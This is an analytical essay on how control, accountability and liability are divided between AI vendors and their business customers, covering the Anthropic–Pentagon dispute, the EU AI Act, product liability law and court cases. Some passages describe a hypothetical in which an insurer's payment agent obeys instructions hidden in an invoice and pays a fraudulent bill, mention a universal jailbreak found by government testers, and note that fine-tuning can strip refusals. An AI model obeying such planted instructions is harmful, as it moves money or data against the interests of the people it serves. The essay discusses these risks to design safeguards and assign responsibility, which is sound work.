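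The argument for limiting surveillance holds whether or not the model works. Anthropic believed that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was never written to address. If so, allowing any "lawful" use is a weak limit, and it fails to protect members of the public who may never learn that a secret program has examined their lives. Harm to third parties like these is the usual reason for not letting the customer control a limit. According to OpenAI, the Pentagon's reply is that mass domestic surveillance is already illegal and that it had no plans to use the model for it. In that case the prohibition would have restricted the Pentagon little, but it would also have protected the public less than Anthropic supposed.

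The case against a vendor veto begins with accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but nobody elected Amodei. Unlike an ordinary customer, a government also has a claim to decide how to balance security against privacy, because it is supposed to represent the people the limit protects. If every vendor could add its own prohibitions to the law, the rules for fighting a war would depend partly on which company had won the contract.

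Another objection is practical. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to the uncertainty created when a vendor of mission-critical AI keeps control over lawful uses. A commander has to know beforehand what a system will do. "Mass surveillance" is not sharply defined, and an officer analyzing a large set of messages may not know whether the vendor would consider it a breach.

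This objection is strong against the vendor's discretion and weaker against fixed rules. A commander can plan around a prohibition that everyone understood before the purchase, but not around the outcome of a phone call to the vendor. Anthropic may have suggested real-time exceptions to add flexibility, but they would have created the problem that Thayer describes.

The objection about democracy applies even to clear rules, and how serious it is depends on what other vendors offer. At the February meeting, Hegseth said that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. If he was right, Anthropic's refusal couldn't decide how the military fights. If only one company had a good enough model, or if every company kept the same prohibitions, a refusal would come much closer to a veto. The second possibility isn't far-fetched, since OpenAI says that several frontier labs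 generally share its limits.

On balance, a vendor should be free to set limits before a sale, but much less free to tighten them once a customer depends on the model. The contract with a company such as the insurer should therefore provide a list of what the filters block, notice before that list changes, an old version that stays available while the insurer tests the new one, and a person who can lift a mistaken block quickly, as the CDC needed. The vendor can reasonably keep the right to act at once against severe misuse.

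### Leaving the vendor

The more easily a customer can leave its vendor, the less power the vendor has over it, so the time a customer needs to leave is a fair measure of its dependence. The events of February and March 2026 tested this for many customers at once. The government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury removed Anthropic's models within a week. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove them, although it considered Anthropic an unacceptable threat.

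The dispute affected private companies that had no part in it. More than a hundred enterprise customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about the label. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration.

The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the government told the California court that the section 3252 label didn't stop contractors from using Claude for other work. Even so, Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reported that lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors after the D.C. ruling to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely. A military supplier may find it simpler to stop using Claude altogether than to prove which of its work doesn't involve it.

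A customer that switches from one proprietary model to another becomes subject to the new vendor's power instead of the old one's. Open weights reduce vendor power more, because nobody can recall a downloaded copy, and a customer that prefers to rent can often get the same model from several hosts.

A company that moves to open weights only to save money also gains this independence and loses the vendor's classifiers and monitoring. It can still come to depend on the model itself, because replacing it takes time even when no vendor can withdraw it.

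A customer can leave a vendor more easily if it has prepared to. The insurer could route its requests through software that can call more than one model, keep its permission checks in its own systems, and rerun its tests on a second model every few months. The substitute may still be weaker, and prompts written for one model often work worse on another. An open-weight substitute is probably good enough for the agent that drafts letters to policyholders. But the insurer may want the best model available for finding flaws in the payment server, and then it has to accept more of the vendor's control.

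Vendors should consider that customers may leave when they decide what to forbid. A customer that leaves over a rule about tone or topics is also no longer bound by the vendor's limits on weapons, so a vendor that wants those limits to reach as many users as possible has good reason to keep its list of prohibitions short.

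## Accountability: who must answer, and with what evidence

A customer that takes over checks from its vendor also becomes responsible for explaining their failures. Accountability is the duty to explain and correct a failure, with evidence that others can check, while liability is the duty to pay for the harm. If an insurer's chatbot shows a policyholder another person's medical report, compensation may end the claim, but a regulator will still want to know which check failed and whether the insurer has fixed it.

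Evidence is the hard part of accountability when the vendor and the customer each run some of the controls. A company can explain a control properly only if it has that control's records, and splitting the controls usually splits the records too.

### Shared responsibility, from the cloud to AI

Cloud companies faced this problem first. According to Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026), when businesses began moving their systems onto rented machines, it was unclear whether the provider or the customer answered for a breach. The industry settled on the shared responsibility model, in which the provider secures the hardware and the software that divides it among customers, and each customer secures its own data, user accounts and settings. The provider's responsibility grows as the customer rents more of the system ready-made.

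Microsoft applies the same idea to AI in three layers: the platform that runs the model, the application built on it, and the way people use it. Whoever does the work at each layer is generally responsible for it. A customer that buys a finished product such as Copilot is mainly responsible for usage, which includes training staff and controlling access. A customer that runs its own model on rented machines is responsible for far more. Oracle's *At the Crossroads of Cloud and AI* similarly argues that a cloud provider is generally not responsible for security flaws in a model the customer chose to run.

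The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, published a more detailed version in May 2026, with contributions from companies including Anthropic, Cisco, IBM and Meta. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) has five layers (business and usage, information, application, platform, and model provider) and calls for "exactly one accountable party" for each component. The split depends on which of four operating models the customer has bought:

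- AI-SaaS (software as a service) is a finished application, such as ChatGPT. The provider answers for the application, its safety systems and the model. The customer answers for its rules of use, its staff training and how it classifies its data.
- AI-PaaS (platform as a service) is a set of rented models on which the customer builds its own application, as on Amazon Bedrock. The customer also answers for the application and its safety systems.
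- Agent-PaaS is a platform for building agents. The customer sets the agents' limits and decides when a person must step in, and the provider supplies the software that coordinates and stops them.
- IaaS (infrastructure as a service) is rented computing on which the customer runs a model itself. The customer answers for guardrails and monitoring as well.

None of the four fits a vendor's sealed model running at the customer's site, where the customer owns the machine and the vendor controls the software. An insurer using such a model would have to negotiate its own division of responsibility.

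### One bad payment, several owners

Suppose the fraudulent €48,000 invoice got through. The insurer had built its invoice agent on Bedrock with a Claude model, and the agent followed the hidden text and paid from an account with a €100,000 limit. CoSAI works through a similar attack, in which injected instructions make a chatbot disclose personal data. Its reasoning carries over to the payment:

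- Anthropic, as model provider, answers for the model's tendency to follow injected instructions and for documenting that weakness.
- AWS, as cloud host, answers for keeping customers' systems separate, so that the damage stays in one account.
- The application's developer answers for the checks that should have stopped the payment.
- The organization using the agent answers for deciding what the agent could reach, and for the response.

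The insurer is both developer and user, so the last two fall on it. It can't close the case by blaming the model, because the most important repair, a limit tied to the clerk, is the insurer's responsibility.

Responsibility for catching the hidden text is less clear. CoSAI makes the model provider accountable for content filtering and the application's developer accountable for application safety systems, and a filter that scans invoices for hidden instructions could count as either. The invoice is also a retrieved document, and CoSAI lists responsibility for retrieved documents on a rented platform as "shared", which contradicts its own rule about one accountable party.

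The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes a matrix of AI controls in 18 domains, and its guidelines contain a similar overlap. *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) calls for customers to screen inputs for adversarial patterns. *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) covers every control in the same matrix, so it calls for model providers to screen inputs too. Two filters stop more attacks than one, but if both miss an attack, each company can blame the other's filter.

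Accountability can also shift without a change to the contract. CoSAI grades agents from L0 (only provides information) to L5 (fully autonomous). An agent that prepares payments for a clerk to approve is at L2, where the application's developer is accountable for its behavior. If the insurer lets the agent pay routine bills without approval, the agent moves to L4, where the supplier of the agent platform shares that accountability. A manager might make this change with one setting. CoSAI advises reviewing the grade every quarter for agents at L3 or above, but the insurer should also review it before removing an approval step.

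CoSAI makes the customer accountable for monitoring and enforcement when employees use outside AI services, and gives the AI company only a supporting role. This works when an employee is careless, but not when the customer itself is misusing the service.

CoSAI's framework is voluntary, and it leaves penalties and liability to laws and contracts.

### Provider and deployer in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act assigns duties to a provider, which develops an AI system and supplies it under its own name, and to a deployer, which uses the system in its work. These roles don't always match vendor and customer, because a customer can be both provider and deployer. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk uses, which include pricing life and health insurance for individuals but probably not paying a repair shop.

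The provider of a high-risk system must supply complete and correct instructions for use, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 13 Transparency and Provision of Information to Deployers* sets out. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must follow those instructions, assign human oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, and monitor the system. If using the system as instructed may create a serious risk, the deployer must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities.

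Proving oversight takes more than an organizational chart. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, lists the evidence: a named reviewer, the decisions that person has authority to make, what triggers their intervention, the escalation route, and a record of what happens when the system goes wrong.

After a serious incident, the deployer must tell the provider immediately, and then the authorities. The provider must file its own report no later than 15 days after either company becomes aware of the incident, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents*. If the provider doesn't answer the deployer within 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's reporting duties, according to the law firm Freshfields.

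Deployers must also keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". Insurers and banks keep these logs as part of their records under financial law. The insurer can record its own prompts and the model's answers, but not the vendor's classifier scores, which may be the best evidence of why a filter let something through. If the insurer moves its prompts and answers into its own storage under one of the newer monitoring designs, it probably must also preserve any that count as logs.

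### When a customer becomes the provider

A customer takes on the provider's duties under the European Commission's *Article 25* if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. An insurer that adapts a general-purpose assistant to price life insurance would meet the third condition.

The original provider must then help. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, specifies that this help includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But the original provider has no such duty if it "clearly specified" that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in a vendor's terms could therefore leave the insurer with the provider's duties and no right to this help.

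A separate rule partly fills the gap by requiring whoever supplies a model for a high-risk system to agree in writing with that system's provider on the information and access the provider needs to comply. The rule exempts free and open-source components but not general-purpose models, so it appears to cover open-weight models too. It is hard to see, though, how a developer could sign an agreement with everyone who downloads its weights.

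The AI Act also places duties on providers of general-purpose models, whatever customers use the models for. Providers must document their models and give information to companies that build on them. Providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", must also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The law firm Latham & Watkins distinguishes this reporting duty from incident reporting on high-risk systems.

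A customer that fine-tunes a model heavily enough becomes the provider of a new one. The Commission's rough threshold is a third of the computing power used to train the original, and the insurer's extra training on claims letters would use far less. For smaller changes, Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) found that neither the Act nor the Commission's guidelines settle who must ensure the modified model complies. Hossain and colleagues found that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, so the safeguards could change while nobody has a clear duty to update the documentation.

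### Which dates apply after the 2026 amendments

The July amendments postponed most of the high-risk duties, so the insurer has more time than older compliance guides suggest.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2, 2025; the Commission can impose fines from August 2, 2026 |
| Reports of serious incidents with high-risk systems | August 2, 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | December 2, 2026 |
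| Provider and deployer duties for listed high-risk uses, such as pricing life insurance | December 2, 2027 |
| The same duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2028 |

Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives August 2026 as the date for incident reports. That date may have little effect before December 2027, because the amendments also postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk. Systems on the market before the high-risk dates stay exempt until their design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

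Under the new ban, a company may not sell a system that could foreseeably and reproducibly generate the banned images unless it has "reasonable and adequate" protections, whereas a deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of generating them. The regulation's preamble lists refusal training, filters and abuse detection as possible protections, and says that what is reasonable depends partly on how the provider distributes the system. A provider that keeps control through a platform may also have to follow up on misuse. It makes sense to expect more from a company that can do more, but a vendor that hands over its model weights may then be accountable for less.

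Under the amendments, if the same company made both the model and the system, the AI Office alone supervises that company, while national authorities generally supervise the customer. The AI Office can order a company it supervises to retain data needed for an assessment. Such an order might override a zero data retention agreement.

### California and New York

The two main state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, put duties on large developers rather than customers. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, with agreed amendments that brought it close to California's law.

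| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Deadline for reporting a serious safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | California's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
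| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

New York's shorter deadline helps only if the developer knows about the incident. California's deadline starts running when the developer discovers it. If the customer holds the records and runs the investigation, the developer may discover very little, and neither law requires an ordinary business customer to report in the developer's place. A vendor that offers customer-held monitoring should therefore require customers, by contract, to report confirmed incidents within a day or two.

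Both laws also depend on what the developer promises in its framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that what counts as a violation under SB 53 remains legally unclear. The paper scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development. A law that punishes broken promises gives companies a reason to word them vaguely, because it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise to consider something.

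The scores call for some caution because Stelling and several co-authors worked at SaferAI, which had helped develop the scoring criteria. They also graded documents rather than behavior, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. Still, a company that adopted the best practice its competitors had already documented for each criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores don't come only from comparing a young industry with nuclear power.

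### Evidence that neither side can produce alone

The insurer can't inspect classifiers that run on Anthropic's or OpenAI's machines, so it must rely on documents. CoSAI's minimum for a model provider includes model cards, which summarize a model's abilities and test results, and findings from teams that attacked the model. The minimum for a cloud host includes a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an independent auditor assesses whether the company's security controls worked over a period. Such a report could show that only authorized staff changed a filter's settings, but it wouldn't normally show how many dangerous requests the filter misses.

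The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to confirm that customers don't rely solely on their providers' audits and that they get an independent assessment of their own AI operations at least once a year. This is good advice for permission checks and chatbot filters, which the insurer can test on its own material. It doesn't help much with fixed limits on weapons, because the insurer has no experts in the subject and the vendor might suspend its account for sending test questions about pathogens.

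A harmless test phrase would be a partial solution. Antivirus companies have long agreed on a safe file that their products flag as a virus, so that customers can check that the scanner is on. AI vendors could publish a similar phrase for each classifier. If the phrase were blocked, the insurer would know that the filter was running on its account, but not how well it worked.

The vendor's published error rates apply only to the version and settings it tested. If the filter runs at the insurer's site, the vendor needs proof of what is running there, such as attestation, before it can honestly assure a regulator that the filter works. When the insurer's staff investigate the alerts, the vendor may be able to show only that its software sent them.

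To supply the missing evidence without revealing any prompts, the insurer could report how many alerts it received, how quickly someone reviewed each one and what that person decided. CoSAI also recommends scaling the evidence to the agent's autonomy. At L2 and L3, the company tests its override mechanism every quarter and documents the results. At L4 and L5, it tests the kill switch every month or after each deployment. An auditor can check a dated test result much more easily than a policy that calls for human oversight.

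### Outside verification of the vendor's safeguards

Most customers can't test the fixed limits, so someone independent of the vendor has to. Stelling and colleagues found that mechanisms for independent oversight were "largely absent" from the frameworks. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero, although Anthropic scored 75%. The median score for risk treatment, which covers safeguards such as filters and usage monitoring, was 21%. They concluded that without more specific, binding commitments or independent oversight, outsiders have little basis for judging whether the companies' practices are adequate.

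California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors and to disclose how far those assessors were involved, but it doesn't require developers to hire any.

Government testing of Anthropic's classifiers is good evidence that outsiders with deep access can find serious flaws that the vendor has missed. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that it had given the US and UK governments' AI testing institutes several configurations to attack, from an unprotected model to a fully guarded one. The institutes found a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of just patching that one method. However, Anthropic agreed to the testing voluntarily and chose what to publish, so the insurer can't use the results to compare it with other vendors.

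A short public report after each major change to a safeguard would be more useful. It would state who tested which version, for how many hours, what share of dangerous requests got through, and whether the vendor had fixed the flaws. After Anthropic loosened its biology filter in August 2026, an outside tester could have published the missing error rate while keeping the test questions secret.

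## Liability: who pays when a control fails

Good records can establish which control failed, but they don't settle who should pay for the damage. Making whoever runs a control pay when it fails works if only one party could have prevented the harm. With an AI model, the vendor and the customer often both could have prevented it, and making one of them pay for everything leaves the other with little reason to take care.

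### A filter, a permission check and €200,000 of losses

Suppose fraud against the insurer's AI agent costs an average of €200,000 a year (all figures here are invented). The vendor could run a filter for €20,000 a year that halves the loss, and the insurer could run a permission check for €30,000 a year that cuts the loss to a quarter. If the two controls work independently, together they cut the loss to an eighth.

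| Controls in place | Cost of controls | Remaining loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | €200,000 | €200,000 |
| Vendor's filter | €20,000 | €100,000 | €120,000 |
| Insurer's check | €30,000 | €50,000 | €80,000 |
| Both | €50,000 | €25,000 | €75,000 |

The total cost is lowest when the vendor runs the filter and the insurer installs the check, but making one party liable for every loss doesn't achieve this. If the vendor has to reimburse every loss, the insurer has no reason to spend €30,000 on the check, and the total is €120,000. If the insurer bears every loss, it installs the check, but the vendor has no reason to run the filter, and the total is €80,000.

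No fixed split of the loss would give both the vendor and the insurer enough reason to pay for their controls. With the check in place, the filter prevents a further €25,000 of losses, so the vendor will spend €20,000 on the filter only if it bears at least 80% of the loss. With the filter in place, the check prevents a further €75,000, so the insurer will spend €30,000 on the check only if it bears at least 40%. Those shares add up to 120%.

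Guido Calabresi, a legal scholar, argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) for putting the cost of an accident on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. Here that is the insurer, and making it pay gives a result only €5,000 worse than the best one. For other harms it is the vendor, because a permission check on the insurer's payment system can't stop an employee from asking the model how to grow a pathogen.

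A negligence rule can do better. Steven Shavell showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that it can lead both sides to take care when both can help prevent an accident. Under this rule, the vendor pays only if it failed to take reasonable precautions. If courts consider the filter a reasonable precaution, a vendor without one can expect to owe at least €50,000 a year, so it spends the €20,000 on the filter. The insurer then bears the remaining losses, which are €100,000 without its check and €25,000 with it, so it installs the check. The total cost is €75,000.

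This depends on the court getting the numbers roughly right. A judge who overestimated the filter's cost by a third would conclude that it wasn't worth having and excuse the vendor. The judge would also have to know how much the two controls overlap. If they tended to miss the same frauds, so that €30,000 or more of losses remained with both running, the filter really wouldn't be worth its cost. Shavell also pointed out that a party that has taken reasonable care pays nothing for the harm that remains. A vendor with an adequate filter would therefore have little financial reason to turn away risky customers.

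A contract can reach the same result without a court. If the insurer bears all the losses, it could offer the vendor €22,000 a year to run the filter. The vendor would make €2,000 and the insurer would save €3,000. The bargain falls through if negotiating it costs more than €5,000, or if the insurer can't tell whether the filter is running.

The contract between the vendor and the customer doesn't protect outsiders, such as a patient who follows a chatbot's dangerous advice. Outsiders who are harmed need a legal claim that doesn't depend on that contract.

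### The EU's new product liability rules

Some outsiders in Europe will soon have a stronger claim. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and covers products that reach the market or go into service after December 8, 2026 (a correction in May changed the date from December 9). An injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless.

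Software is now explicitly a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. If its purpose is to prevent damage, as with a smoke alarm, the court also considers whether it failed to do so. That test could matter for a company that sells a safety filter as a separate product, although a court has to weigh all the circumstances and no filter catches everything.

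The directive doesn't treat information as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice used similar reasoning under the old rules to reject a claim against an Austrian newspaper, whose health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A vendor could argue that a chatbot's bad medical advice is also information, and the patient would respond that the software producing it was defective. No court has yet had to decide between these arguments under the new rules.

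#### Control through updates

A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It loses this defense if the defect comes from software it controls, including an update or a missing update needed for safety. The manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates, itself or through someone else.

This comes close to making whoever controls a product liable for it. A vendor that runs its model on its own API keeps control, and one that supplies new versions through a cloud host probably does too. A customer's site is different, because a manufacturer isn't liable for a missing security update if it supplied the update and the product's owner didn't install it. A sovereign-cloud operator that blocks a vendor's updates may therefore take over some of the risk. This could give vendors a reason to hand over control, although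 they would still be liable for defects present at delivery.

#### Models as components

Suppose a software company builds a medication app on a vendor's model, and a wrong dose injures a patient. The app company is liable for defects in the whole product, including the vendor's model. If a defect in the model made the app defective, the vendor is also liable. The patient can claim the full amount from either company, and the one that pays can try to recover from the other under national law.

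The vendor has a defense if the defect is due to the app's design or the app company's instructions. It could argue, for example, that the app should have checked every dose against the patient's record. The vendor can't reduce the patient's compensation by showing that a hacker exploited the flaw, although the patient's own negligence can reduce it.

#### Substantial modification

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and supplies it or puts it into service, counts as a manufacturer. Where safety law sets no other threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in the original risk assessment, and also changes or increases the danger.

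A customer that fine-tunes an open-weight model until it stops refusing dangerous requests would seem to qualify as a manufacturer. But OpenAI foresaw this modification when it tested gpt-oss-120b before release, so the definition, read literally, might not cover the customer. A developer's careful risk assessment could therefore help the customer that removed the safeguards. A court would probably try to avoid that result. The customer could also count as a manufacturer on other grounds, for instance if it sold the modified model under its own name.

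A modification that the vendor authorizes remains within the vendor's control. A vendor that approves looser filters for a hospital could therefore still be liable for any resulting harm, so it has good reason to record the conditions of its approval.

Free and open-source software is exempt only if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity. Supply can be commercial even at no charge, so an AI company can't assume that the exemption covers weights it gives away. For the same reason, Januschewsky (2026) doubts in *Neue Produkthaftung* that a free tool on a company's website would qualify. A business that builds exempt software into its own product is liable for the software's defects.

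Januschewsky also argues that a tax adviser who drafts letters with ChatGPT doesn't become a manufacturer by using it. That seems right, but the insurer could count as a manufacturer if it builds its own agent, because the definition includes someone who develops a product for their own use.

### What the directive leaves out

Only people can be victims under the directive, not companies, although a health insurer that has paid a victim's bills may take over the victim's claim. It covers three kinds of damage:

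- death and injury, including medically recognized psychological harm
- damage to property, unless the victim uses it exclusively for work
- destruction or corruption of data that the victim doesn't use for work

According to the preamble by the European Parliament and Council, financial loss, a breach of privacy or discrimination does not trigger liability on its own. That excludes most of what usually goes wrong in an enterprise. An insurer whose AI agent pays a fraudulent invoice has no claim, because it is a company and has lost only money. A policyholder whose medical report leaks has to claim under data protection law. The contract usually determines who bears losses between businesses, and it may favor whoever wrote it. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reported that JPMorgan makes the client bear the losses from its AI agent.

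A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault-based claims involving AI easier to prove, but the European Commission withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed the Italian MEP Brando Benifei about the gaps this left, including how to assign responsibility along the chain from model to user. In October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament were split over bringing such rules back.

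#### Evidence in court

The directive makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it holds. If the company does not, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, such as, in some cases, a legal duty to keep logs. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may only have to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

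The company may rebut these presumptions, but it needs records to do so. A vendor with zero data retention has few embarrassing conversations to disclose, but it also has little evidence that its filter worked. If the customer holds the records, the vendor should have a contractual right to use them in its defense.

#### Which countries are ready

A directive takes effect through national laws, which were due by December 9. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Germany has since finished. Its parliament adopted the law in October, and *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) describes it as the first comprehensive revision of German product liability since 1989. Austria had consulted on a draft but had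 no government bill as of December 4, according to Januschewsky.

If a country misses the deadline, a victim there generally can't rely on the directive itself in a claim against a private company. The court would have to apply the existing national law and interpret it in line with the directive as far as possible.

The national laws will also differ somewhat. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defense might cover an entirely new kind of jailbreak. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it for most products. Finland and Sweden also propose a lower threshold for presuming a defect in complex cases, and the EU's courts may have to decide whether the directive permits that.

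### American rules for suppliers to expert buyers

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law that judges have developed case by case. Three doctrines matter for a vendor whose customers are businesses with their own engineers.

The component parts doctrine protects a company that supplies a sound part to the maker of a dangerous product. Under the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law, which many courts follow, the supplier is liable if the part itself is defective, or if the supplier substantially participated in integrating the part and the integration made the finished product defective. A vendor that only provides an API has a good argument that its model is a general-purpose part. The argument weakens if the vendor's engineers help design the customer's agent.

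In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued after her 14-year-old son, who had used the Character.AI chatbot, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida let her claim against Google proceed on the theory that Google had supplied a component and taken a substantial part in integrating its models into the product. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the ruling shows that such a claim can survive an early challenge, but not that it would succeed at trial.

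The sophisticated user doctrine limits a manufacturer's duty to warn. In *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), California's Supreme Court held that a manufacturer didn't have to warn a trained air-conditioning technician about a danger that such technicians should know. By the same logic, a vendor may not need to explain prompt injection to an insurer's security team.

If a product endangers people further down the supply chain than the buyer, the supplier needs the sophisticated intermediary defense. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), an asbestos case, the California Supreme Court required the supplier to show that it actually and reasonably relied on its knowledgeable buyer to pass on the warning. An AI vendor would struggle to show such reliance if it knew its customer was giving a chatbot to the public without any warning.

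Neither version excuses a defective design, and both assume that the buyer understands the danger. That assumption is plausible for prompt injection, which is public knowledge, but much less so for weaknesses that only the vendor's testers have found.

The third doctrine covers a duty that a company takes on voluntarily. Under section 324A of the American Law Institute's Restatement (Second) of Torts, someone who undertakes a service needed to protect others may be liable for physical harm if they perform it carelessly. The claimant must also show that the carelessness increased the risk, that the provider had taken over a duty someone else owed the victim, or that people relied on the service. For example, an inspector who agrees to check a factory's boilers can owe a duty to the workers. A vendor that promises to monitor for dangerous misuse might similarly owe a duty to the people whom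 the misuse would hurt.

### Does watching customers create liability?

A vendor's lawyers could conclude from this that it is safer not to monitor conversations. Monitoring might create a duty that didn't exist before, and a company that flagged a dangerous conversation and did nothing will have a harder time in court than one that never knew about it. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, made this kind of argument when they sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that its systems had flagged hundreds of their son's messages for self-harm and that nobody intervened.

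In 1995 a New York court held in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* that an online service could be liable as a publisher for its users' posts because it screened them. A federal court had earlier protected a rival that did not screen posts. Congress thought this difference discouraged screening, and largely removed the disincentive in 1996 with section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Courts have not settled whether section 230 protects a model's maker from liability for the model's own output.

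Not monitoring also carries risks, and they are growing. A vendor that promises to monitor only has to take reasonable care in doing so, which means that if it reviews alerts sensibly, it isn't liable just because it missed one. A vendor that doesn't monitor at all could be negligent for failing to do so. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for lost barges partly because the tugs had no working radios to receive storm warnings, even though most of the industry didn't carry them either. Several leading AI vendors now monitor for misuse, so a competitor would find it hard to argue that monitoring is impractical.

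The argument against monitoring is even weaker in Europe, where a manufacturer can be liable without fault. Monitoring doesn't create that liability, but it can prevent some of the injuries that lead to claims.

A vendor that watches and responds is probably safer from liability than one that does neither, and the worst position is to collect alerts that nobody reads. In the new designs, where the customer investigates, the insurer also knows about a planned attack once its security team has received an alert, and ignoring that alert could be strong evidence of negligence. The vendor should promise only what it does, so if it sends alerts without checking whether anyone acts on them, its contract and advertising should make that clear.

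### Cases that divide vendors from deployers

In the simplest cases, the deployer pays. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its website's chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The software's supplier was not a party to the case.

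*Mobley v. Workday* tests the opposite approach, in which the injured person sues only the vendor. According to *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026), Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

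American discrimination law covers an employer's agents as well as the employer. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination against Workday but let those about discriminatory effects proceed. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court didn't accept that Workday was an employment agency, since nothing suggested that it recruited candidates. But Workday could be an agent of its customers, because they had plausibly delegated to it the work of rejecting and advancing applicants.

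In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for older applicants to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026, Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reported that claims under California law could also go ahead, because Workday has its headquarters there.

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on November 10 Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the group and refuse to certify broader classes. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and argues that each customer turns on and configures the features. It also says the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. The hearing is set for March 9, 2027, and no court has found that Workday's software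 discriminated against anyone.

Chang proposes a test for such cases based on who holds the power to decide. A searchable database with no scoring is only a tool, so the employer alone is responsible for how it uses the database. If software rejects applicants before any human reads their files, the vendor is an agent. If the software only makes recommendations, the vendor's status depends on whether recruiters really consider them or almost always follow them. Under this test, the publisher of open weights isn't an agent, because no employer has delegated anything to it.

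Two other cases help mark the boundaries. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 over a false statement by ChatGPT. The journalist who received the statement recognized within about 90 minutes that it was false, and Chang treats him as the one who decided what to do with it. In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in January 2026, applicants sued another hiring software company under credit-reporting laws rather than as an agent. Chang links that choice to the product, which recommends candidates but leaves rejections to recruiters.

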